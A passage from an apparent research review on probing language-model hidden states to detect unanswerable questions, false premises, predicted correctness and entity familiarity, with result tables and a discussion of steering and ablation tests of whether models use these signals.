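The choice of layer also affects transfer from KUQ to SUM. KUQ probes scored an AUROC above 0.65 on SUM in one model at the layers used for the six datasets, but in three models at the layers chosen earlier using four datasets. A probe trained on math and passages together also did better on SelfAware than the SelfAware-to-SUM scores might suggest, reaching 0.85 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.68 in Ministral. These scores are optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer using SelfAware's own labels, but the probe could not have learned SelfAware's philosophical tone during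 training.

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reliably within a ground. They make no claim about separation between grounds, and the evidence supports that caution. After whitening, no model shows a reliable extra distance for the known unknowns. Correcting for wording or changing the layer weakens the separation in some models but not in others.

### False premises and invented names

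Wagner's results favor a shared component. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on questions about real and invented countries. Wagner also tested SelfAware probes on CREPE's false premises in five models, and they scored 0.65 to 0.70, only 0.01 to 0.06 below probes trained on CREPE itself. Wagner concludes that the datasets share one answerability direction. Lavi and colleagues likewise found that their passage direction generalizes beyond passages "to some extent".

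The small gap resembles the case where two grounds share a direction but one has a weaker signal. However, CREPE's own mean-difference directions scored 0.07 to 0.11 higher than the transferred probes, so the trained CREPE probes were not the best comparison. The two probes could also have similar AUROCs but rank questions differently. For example, one might detect false premises about medicine and the other false premises about history. We could check this by testing whether their scores correlate within each class.

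Training a classifier on several kinds of unanswerable question can improve coverage without showing that one signal covers them all. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on signals from inside the model, using KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Across 12 models, it correctly classified 73% to 80% of questions from SelfAware and 86% to 95% from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps. But SelfAware covers the same kind of unanswerable question as KUQ and has similar wording cues, and HotpotQA resembles MuSiQue. A classifier could also learn a separate signal for each kind and flag a question if any of them is strong. Such a classifier would be useful in practice, but its accuracy wouldn't be evidence that the model has a single concept of unanswerability.

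Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared directions for three reasons to abstain, using pairs that share a template:

- **Ambiguity:** "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" against the same question about the 2006 film.
- **Fictional entities:** a question about who wrote an invented novel against the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*.
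- **Harmful requests:** a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock against one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

Each mean-difference direction comes from 64 pairs, mainly in Qwen3-4B. At the layers where each direction had the largest effect on the model's replies, the cosine similarities were 0.16 between ambiguity and fictional entities, 0.19 between fictional entities and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. The directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, at angles of 79 to 85 degrees. Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The measured values are larger, so the directions probably overlap somewhat, but hidden states don't vary equally in all directions, which makes larger chance overlaps more common.

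Low similarity could also come from noise. The ambiguity pairs were poorly separated in the hidden states, and a noisy estimate of a direction will have low similarity to every other direction. Comparing directions estimated from two halves of the ambiguity pairs would show how noisy the estimate is.

Despite the small overlap, Itai and colleagues found that changing the hidden states along one direction often affected abstention for the other reasons. The ambiguity direction affected replies about fictional entities but not harmful requests, while the other two directions each affected all three kinds of abstention. The model could easily answer the request about picking a lock, so unanswerability can't be what that request shares with a question about an invented novel. A shared tendency to decline is more plausible, and it would also help a probe trained on one reason for abstaining work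 on another.

### The same question in another language

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, changed the language of unanswerable questions while keeping the reason they can't be answered the same. Human annotators created pairs such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", which has a false premise, and "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?", which doesn't. The researchers translated these questions from English into seven other languages. They also built a five-language dataset of questions about real and non-existent entities.

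In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred best across languages at layer 19 and worst at layer 3. Even at layer 19, the accuracy of the false-premise probe trained on English fell from 89% on English to 79% on Khmer. Probes trained on languages with little text in the model's training data, such as Khmer, transferred more evenly.

Much of the loss came from a constant shift between the hidden states of the two languages. The researchers computed the average hidden state for the same questions in each language and added the difference to every state in the target language. This substantially improved transfer, just as moving the threshold helped when longer passages shifted every score. They then used translated question pairs to fit a matrix that maps states in one language to states in the other, and this nearly eliminated the remaining loss. Neither method requires labels for whether the target-language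 questions are answerable.

Mapping could work better than using a language's own probe. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Thai, 88.3%, came from mapping Thai states into the Chinese space and applying the Chinese probe. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that mapping into another language's space may remove irrelevant detail.

Translation is a good control for vocabulary. A classifier based on English word counts would be almost useless on Khmer, because only numbers and names such as "ChatGPT" would carry over. The probes must therefore detect something more abstract than particular English words.

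However, the study concerns the limits of the model's knowledge, not unanswerability in general. A model can detect the false premise that Google released ChatGPT only if it has learned who did, and it can identify an invented entity only if it can distinguish the name from real but obscure ones. The results suggest that this kind of detection is similar across languages, but they don't show that it has anything in common with detecting that a passage lacks the answer.

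### From single questions to conversations

In a conversation, a question can start out unanswerable and become answerable. Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark of 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task over several turns. In one, Maria says she has made 6 trays of muffins. Later turns reveal that each tray holds 12, that she donates a quarter of the muffins, and that she sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The model needs all four facts to work out how much she will raise. The benchmark also includes programming tasks and tasks that turn data into sentences. It has 1,661 labelled turns, and each turn is labelled underspecified until the user has supplied everything the task requires.

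The researchers applied their single-question probes to these turns in four models. In three of the models, the probes scored 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked well on single questions. The best scores, 0.77 to 0.85, came from the first one or two layers and probably reflect surface features in part. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, the probe indicated too early that the model had enough information, by an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns.

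One possible reason for the scores below chance is that early turns are usually underspecified and later ones usually aren't. If the probe's output rose with conversation length for any reason, it would rate later turns as less answerable than early ones, which is usually wrong. The model's own replies also seem to interfere, since removing them from the prompt raised the best score for Granite from 0.79 to 0.83.

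Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached 0.93 to 0.94, but ranking turns by how far through the conversation they came, without reading them, also gave 0.93. The researchers therefore compared turns with the same number, such as the second turn of every conversation. On turns two to four, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the user's messages got 0.79.

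The hidden states contain information about whether the user has said enough, but these probes give no evidence that the model computes anything beyond what can be read from the words. The mean-difference direction for conversations was also 57 to 81 degrees from the space spanned by the single-question directions. Kamiński and colleagues therefore trained the probes for their dialogue gate on conversations instead of reusing the single-question probes. The gate determines when the model should ask for more information.

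## Comparing the probe with the model's own confidence and knowledge

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, but any user can ask a model whether it is sure. If the model's stated confidence or output probabilities identified unanswerable questions just as well, the signal wouldn't be hidden, and a probe would be an awkward way to get it. Even if the probe does better, we still need to check that it detects unanswerability itself rather than hard questions or unfamiliar names, which often occur with it.

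### Confidence scores from the output

Output confidence is a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. One version averages the logarithms of these probabilities. If a model answers the whale question with two tokens that have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the average is −0.46. An answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.95 averages −0.03, so it counts as more confident. Another version uses the entropy of the first token, which is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

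Both versions depend on the choice of words, so a model that splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" gets a lower score, although both name the same president. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) therefore had models of up to 52 billion parameters assess themselves in two other ways.

To measure P(True), the model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)", that is, to the proposed answer being right. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities didn't match how often the answers were right. Calibration improved with 20 examples. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of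 its own answers before it judged one of them also helped.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model can answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict this before proposing any answer. The training target was the fraction of 30 sampled answers that were correct. They added a small output layer and finetuned the whole model along with it, so this is not a probe on an unchanged model. After training on trivia questions, the largest model separated the trivia it knew from the trivia it didn't with an AUROC of 0.86. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.85 when the training included LAMBADA and other tasks.

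One of their examples is close to the problem of unanswerable questions. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. When the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, it rose to 78%, although the training had never paired questions with articles. P(IK) can therefore respond to information in the prompt. But this example only compares having an article with having none, so it doesn't show whether P(IK) would stay low for an article that is on the right topic but lacks the answer, as with the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

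Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether P(IK) reflects what the particular model knows or only how hard the question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model B got right. Model B's corresponding averages were 0.48 and 0.41. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the differences are small, and general difficulty could account for much of the rest of the score.

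### Asking about SelfAware's questions

Wagner compared these scores with hidden-state probes on SelfAware. His version of P(IK) involves no training. He asks the model "Can you correctly answer the following question? Answer yes or no" and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. For output confidence, he trained a logistic classifier on the average log-probability and the first-token entropy, so that it could learn from labelled questions as the hidden-state probe does. The table gives the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions, along with each model's accuracy on the answerable ones.

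| Model | Accuracy | Output confidence, trained | P(IK) | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

All of these are below the 0.97 to 0.99 of the hidden-state probes, but P(IK) is limited as a detector of unanswerable questions because it measures whether the model thinks it can answer. If Gemma assessed itself perfectly, it would reply "yes" to the 28% of answerable questions it gets right and "no" to everything else. The answerable questions it gets wrong would then tie with the unanswerable ones, and the AUROC for answerability would be 0.28 + 0.72/2, or 0.64. For the other models, perfect self-assessment would give about 0.65 to 0.71.

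Gemma's 0.88 is therefore too high to come from accurate self-assessment. Its average P(IK) on the answerable questions was 0.77, though it got only 28% of them right. Gemma's P(IK) seems to reflect whether a question is the kind that has an answer, although the prompt was about whether Gemma knew the answer. The Qwen models' scores are close to what perfect self-assessment would produce, but poor self-assessment could produce them too.

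The same limit applies to output confidence. A score that perfectly predicted which answers were right would reach only 0.64 to 0.71 on these models, unless it could also separate wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Part of the gap between output confidence and the probe therefore arises because output confidence measures whether an answer is right rather than whether the question is answerable.

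The probe trains on labelled questions, so it could also exploit SelfAware's wording, whereas a yes-or-no prompt gives the model no labelled examples. A model that generated "Nobody knows" with high probability would get a high confidence score on an unanswerable question, even though it had correctly abstained.

Output confidence is sometimes informative. On Wagner's questions about real and invented countries, it reached 0.90 in Gemma, because the model's confidence in its words was lower when the country didn't exist. Output confidence does poorly when the model answers fluently despite the problem in the question.

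### Asking about false premises

CREPE is a fairer test because the wording of its questions reveals little about whether they are answerable. Wagner added a third kind of self-assessment, a premise check, in which he asked the model, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" The last column shows results for the probe that he trained on SelfAware and applied to CREPE without retraining.

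| Model | Output confidence, trained | P(IK) | P(True) | Premise check | SelfAware probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

No output score exceeds 0.67. Output confidence is at or near chance even after training, so the models' word probabilities are about the same whether or not the premise is true. Abstentions probably don't explain this, because in a sample of 120 false-premise questions, Llama never explicitly challenged the premise unless the prompt invited it to.

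The SelfAware probe does only slightly better than asking the model. It scores 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the best self-assessment in four models and 0.01 lower in Gemma. With about 500 test questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. The hidden states have a clear advantage only with a mean-difference direction computed from labelled CREPE questions, which reaches 0.74 to 0.78. So the states contain information about false premises that these output scores miss, but extracting it took examples of false premises.

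The premise check would also rarely warn a user who saw only the model's yes or no answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 0.93 that a question was sound when it was, and 0.84 when it wasn't. These probabilities still rank questions better than chance.

The evidence shows that a model's confidence in a single reply fails to identify most unanswerable questions, and that direct questions to models of this size recover some of the signal but not all of it. It can't show that the signal is undetectable in every output, because Wagner didn't test everything a model can output. He didn't sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning, a method known as semantic entropy. He also didn't measure the probability of the word "unanswerable" when the prompt offers it as an option, although that word often appeared among the runner-up replies in the 2023 experiment.

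### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

A model can fail by answering an answerable question wrongly or by answering a question that has no answer. To see which failure each score detects, Wagner divided the SelfAware questions into three groups: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. Each model's sample had 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, except Qwen2.5-3B's, which had 120 of each. Accuracy was low, so each model had only about 36 to 63 correct answers, divided between training and testing.

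In Gemma, average output confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions, in units of one standard deviation. Gemma was therefore about as confident on unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones it got wrong. The answerability probe gave averages of 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it put correct and wrong answers together and unanswerable questions far away. The other models showed much the same pattern, as the differences between the group averages show:

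| Model | Confidence: correct − wrong | Confidence: wrong − unanswerable | Probe: correct − wrong | Probe: wrong − unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.93 | −0.32 | 0.01 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 1.77 |

The probe's training could have caused this result. Correct and wrong answers shared the label "answerable", so training rewarded the probe for giving them similar scores. Wagner therefore trained another direction using only correct answers and unanswerable questions. These two groups differ both in whether the question has an answer and in whether the model gets it right, so the new direction could separate them by either difference.

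When he applied this direction to wrong answers that were not used to find it, they still fell near the correct ones. The direction separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. On a scale where the average unanswerable question is 0 and the average correctly answered question is 1, wrong answers averaged 0.85 in Gemma and 0.71 in Qwen2.5-14B. The direction therefore contains some information about correctness, and more of it in the larger models.

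This rules out the shared label as the explanation, but not SelfAware's wording. A probe that detected only a question's genre would also group wrong answers with correct ones, because both are answers to factual trivia. CREPE can't settle this because Wagner had no correctness labels for its long answers, which are too hard to mark automatically. Repeating the test on minimal pairs would be more informative.

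Whether a probe or output confidence better predicts correctness depends on the model. Wagner also trained probes on the hidden states to predict whether the model would answer an answerable question correctly. They scored 0.64 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-3B, well below output confidence, which scored 0.82 and 0.80. But in Qwen2.5-14B, the probe scored 0.86 and output confidence only 0.64. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.75 for the Qwen2.5-3B probe, but in the larger models the hidden states clearly encode correctness as well as answerability.

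### Predicting success before the answer begins

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied such correctness probes in more detail. Every question in their study has an answer, and the label records whether the model answers correctly. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then graded the model's answer. The probe is the direction from the mean hidden state for incorrectly answered questions to the mean for correctly answered ones. They chose the layer using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and excluded those questions from the rest of the study.

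The six models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared the probe with the confidence each model stated as a percentage, and with a classifier given only the question. This classifier used embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, so it is a much stronger baseline than a bag of words. The table shows the AUROC for two of the models, with the probe and the question-only classifier both trained on TriviaQA.

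| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Question only | Stated confidence | Mistral 7B: probe | Question only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
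| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

On TriviaQA itself, the question-only classifier beat the probe in five of the six models, so the wording and topic of a trivia question are good predictors of whether a model will get it right. On questions about birth years and cities, however, the probe beat both baselines in every model. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's chance of success that the question-only classifier did not learn. The probe's failure on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, suggests that it detects whether the model can recall a fact rather than whether the model will be right in general.

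Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Those questions scored low along the direction, lower than most questions the models got wrong. The training had counted these replies as incorrect, which explains the low scores but not why they were lower than the scores for other incorrect replies. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction could also represent confidence.

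The probe might also be measuring how familiar the subject is. Among Mistral's birth-year questions, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. All three are famous, so a probe that measured fame would also give them high scores.

Similarly, a correctness probe that has only been tested across questions might be recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict if its final answer will be correct. Across questions, the states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty. They could still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question, which difficulty can't do.

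### Recall or truthfulness

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, whether or not its answer is true. Their main example is Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu but whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a real association to produce a false answer. If it wrongly says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no such association to use, so it may have produced that error in a different way.

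To test this, the researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 sentences based on facts in the database Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention to the subject's name blocked. If this changed the next-word probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as "associated", because the model had relied heavily on the subject. They classed the remaining errors as "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

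They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. The table shows the AUROC in the two models.

| Signal | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
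| Hidden state at the last token, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The hidden states, the output probability and the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page are all good indicators that the model has nothing to recall. When the model recalls a misleading association, only the hidden states do better than chance, and only slightly. An overall score can hide this weakness. Errors from such associations made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a single probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the others would score 0.89 overall.

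Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% of those about the least popular.

The two kinds of error are not sharply distinct, because the dividing line is an average on a continuous scale, and many correct answers must themselves fall below it. Errors are also labelled as associated because they depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so the labelling itself creates some similarity between associated errors and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results. As a check, they disrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, which the labelling had not used directly, and again found similar effects for correct answers and associated errors.

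*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar limit. A probe applied just before the answer was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but it failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. We would expect this if the probe detects whether the model has a definite answer to recall.

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states within the answer to predict whether the answer was true, using 12 models and four datasets. For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the probe would read the hidden state at "Columbia". They then blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

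They called a case "question-anchored" if the verdict changed and "answer-anchored" if it didn't. In answer-anchored cases, the probe's output stayed almost the same even when the model processed the answer without the question, so the evidence about truth comes from the answer itself. Models may fall back on certain stock answers when they lack the fact, and the probe may learn to recognize those answers.

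These results partly support Cheang and colleagues. Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects than answer-anchored ones, which tended to be about obscure subjects, so the evidence available to the probe depends on whether the model has the knowledge. But the results also show that a probe on the last prompt token misses some evidence, because the model hasn't generated the answer yet. Luo, Peng and colleagues report that, on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe on the answer has an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.89, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for P(True).

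The division into pathways depends partly on the probe. A verdict close to the threshold changes more easily than one far from it, so the method may partly sort cases by the probe's certainty. The study also excluded replies where the model declined to answer. Because it didn't separate associated errors from the rest, we can't tell whether reading the answer would help with cases like Obama and Chicago.

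### What each probe would show about knowledge

None of the questions in these studies of recall is unanswerable, but their results suggest a cheaper explanation for some probes that seem to detect unanswerability. Such a probe might only detect whether the model finds something to recall. We can separate the possible explanations by choosing questions on which they disagree:

| Question | Has an answer? | Familiar subject? | Would the model be right? |
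|---|---|---|---|
| When was Albert Einstein born? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where was Barack Obama born? (The model replies "Chicago".) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who taught at a small village school in 1911? | Yes | No | No |
| In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | No | Yes | No |
| How old is an invented person? | No | No | No |

Probes for unanswerability, correctness and familiarity could all get a perfect score on a dataset that contained only questions like the first and the last. The question about Obama separates correctness from the other two. The questions about the village teacher and Marie Curie separate unanswerability from familiarity, because a familiarity probe would flag the question about the teacher and miss the one about Curie's third prize.

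Familiarity can't easily explain the results on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue's minimal pairs, where answerable and unanswerable questions mostly concern the same subjects. It is a more plausible explanation for results on questions about invented people or countries. CREPE resembles the Curie question, since its false premises are mostly about everyday subjects. The signal is much weaker on CREPE than on SelfAware, as we would expect if familiarity normally helps the probe, but the loss of wording cues would also weaken it.

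Any claim that the model "knows" something should therefore specify what it knows. A successful familiarity probe is evidence that the model recognizes the subject. A successful correctness probe is evidence that the model's states encode its chance of answering correctly, which is closer to knowing its own limits. Only a probe that separates the question about the village teacher from the one about Marie Curie's third prize is evidence that the states encode something about the question itself, and even then the model might not use that information.

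*Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer or abstain. The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Not One Belief* also describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found that a probe for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. A model's stated confidence may therefore indicate whether it will give its answer, while a different part of its hidden state better predicts whether that answer is right.

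## Testing whether the signal affects what the model says

A probe can read information that the model never uses. For example, a failed search for the treaty's name may produce a different last hidden state than a successful search would, even if no later layer uses the difference. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers change the hidden states and see whether its replies change.

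### What each intervention tests

Suppose answerable questions average 2 along some direction and unanswerable ones average 7. Researchers can change these values in several ways:

| Change to every hidden state | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 |
| Add 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Subtract 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Set the value to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the value to the overall average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

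Adding the direction to the hidden states tests whether a higher value along it is enough to make the model abstain. If the model starts to abstain, something later in the network responds to the direction. But this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in normal use, because adding a large amount can produce values, such as 12, that no real prompt would.

Subtracting from the signal tests whether a lower value makes the model answer. The gap of 5 between answerable and unanswerable questions stays the same, so the hidden states still encode which questions are unanswerable.

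Setting every value along the direction to the same number removes the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. If the model then abstains equally often on both, it was relying on the direction. If nothing changes, either the model wasn't using the direction or it also had the information elsewhere. The overall average is a better choice than zero, which is below both averages in this example and would also push every question towards the answerable side. The erasure in the 2023 experiment made the class averages equal but left some variation along the direction.

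Papers use the word "ablation" for both subtraction and removal, although only removal tests whether the model needs the signal.

### Controls for a causal claim

Any large enough change to a hidden state will disturb the output, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones. They usually use random vectors of the same length, but this control may be too weak, because hidden states vary little along most random directions and the model may barely respond to changes along them.

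Sadeghi and Becker therefore match directions by their side effect, which is how much each intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences. They measure this with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. In their main experiments, they compare directions at a divergence of 0.0013 to 0.0028. For a choice between two equally likely words, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 53–47.

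Researchers also need to report the effect on answerable questions, since a model that abstains on everything would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones. And they need to check that the replies are still fluent. If the scoring counts every reply that isn't a recognised abstention as an answer, a model that starts producing nonsense will seem more willing to answer.

### Adding and subtracting the unanswerability direction

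Lavi and colleagues chose their direction because adding it made the first token of "unanswerable" more likely. They then tested how it affected complete replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They added multiples of the direction at one layer and one token while the models answered validation questions from the four passage datasets, with the same abstention prompt. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply abstained.

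| Strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly affects whether the models abstain. At +2, they abstained on almost every unanswerable question, which must include most of those they had answered overconfidently. At −2, they answered about 80% of the questions whose passage lacked the answer. The −2 setting subtracts the direction, although the paper calls this ablation. Subtraction preserves the gap between the classes, so the remaining difference in abstention rates (19.4% versus 2.0%) is unsurprising.

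The paper's main claim, that adding the direction causes abstention in 96% of cases, combines answerable and unanswerable questions. At that strength, the models behave almost the same way on both kinds, and a model that replied "unanswerable" to everything would do about as well. Adding less of the direction might be more selective. Suppose the model abstains when the value along the direction exceeds 6, overconfidently answered questions average 5, and answerable ones average 2. Adding 2 would make the model abstain on a typical overconfident case but not on a typical answerable question, while adding 5 would make it abstain on both. Lavi and colleagues also tested intermediate strengths, and report that abstention rose sharply on both kinds of question in every dataset and model.

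The size of these pushes is unclear. The paper's formula gives the direction a length of 1 before scaling, so a strength of 2 would add a vector of length 2. But Sadeghi and Becker found that hidden states near the middle of Gemma-3-12B have a length of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in a similar Llama model. Adding a vector of length 2 would change the Gemma states by about 0.005%, which could hardly make the model abstain on everything. The strengths are probably multiples of the full difference between the class averages. If so, +2 moves the hidden state for a typical answerable question well past that for a typical unanswerable one.

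The paper doesn't report results for steering along random directions or check whether the steered replies are fluent. These omissions matter little for the result at +2, because random damage would rarely produce coherent statements that the passage lacks the answer. They matter more at −2, because GPT-4o mini, which judges the replies, would probably count nonsense as an answer. Its instructions give the reply "abc" as an example of an attempt to answer. A manual check found that GPT-4o mini had classified all 50 replies correctly, but the paper doesn't report whether any came from steered models.

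### Recognition or the decision to abstain

Suppose the model first detects that the passage doesn't name the whale treaty, then decides to abstain, and finally selects the word "unanswerable". Strengthening any of these steps would produce the same reply, so the steering results can't show whether the direction represents the detection or the decision, although the selection rule favours the later steps.

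The 2023 erasure was applied at the last layer, but Lavi and colleagues intervened near the middle of each model, which leaves many layers to process the change. Even so, a vector added in the middle can carry through directly to the output. Researchers could check for this by taking the dot product of the direction with the output vector for "un". A large value would suggest that the direction partly bypasses the later layers.

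A stronger test would vary whether "yes" or "no" means the information is missing, by asking either "Does the passage name the treaty?" or "Does the passage leave out the treaty's name?" If the direction represents a missing answer, adding it should push the model towards "no" on the first question and "yes" on the second. If it represents a general tendency to decline, adding it should make the model decline to answer both.

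That possibility is realistic, because the harmful-request direction of Itai and colleagues also affected abstention on questions about fictional entities.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, chose their directions without using the model's refusals. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and later repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

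They then searched for sparse autoencoder features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. To find features that worked for all four kinds of name, they ranked each feature by its worst result across the four. The selected unknown-name feature in the 2B model was active for "20 Angry Men" but not "12 Angry Men". It was active for 53% of 283 songs released after the training cutoff, while the known-name feature was active for 6%.

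The researchers found these features in the base model, the version before chat training, and tested them in the chat model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise. They used 100 questions about unknown names for each type and compared the effects with those of 10 random features:

- **Adding the unknown-name direction** to Gemma 2 2B raised refusals to almost 100%.
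- **Removing it**, by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along it, greatly reduced refusals.
- **Adding the known-name direction** reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model had refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer after steering.

These results are stronger evidence of recognition than those of Lavi and colleagues. Ferrando and colleagues selected directions based only on whether the model knew facts about the names, so the selection did not favour directions that cause refusals. They suggest that chat training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had.

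The directions affected more than refusals. Some attention heads, the parallel units in an attention module, normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names. It also weakened the model's preference for "Yes" when it was asked "Are you sure you know" a player, film, city or song that it did know. A direction that only triggered stock refusals would be unlikely to have all these effects.

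However, the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, and the replies sometimes deteriorated. For example, Gemma 2 2B originally said that the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At moderate strengths, it said it lacked the information. At a strength of 500, which was within the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths its replies began with stray characters.

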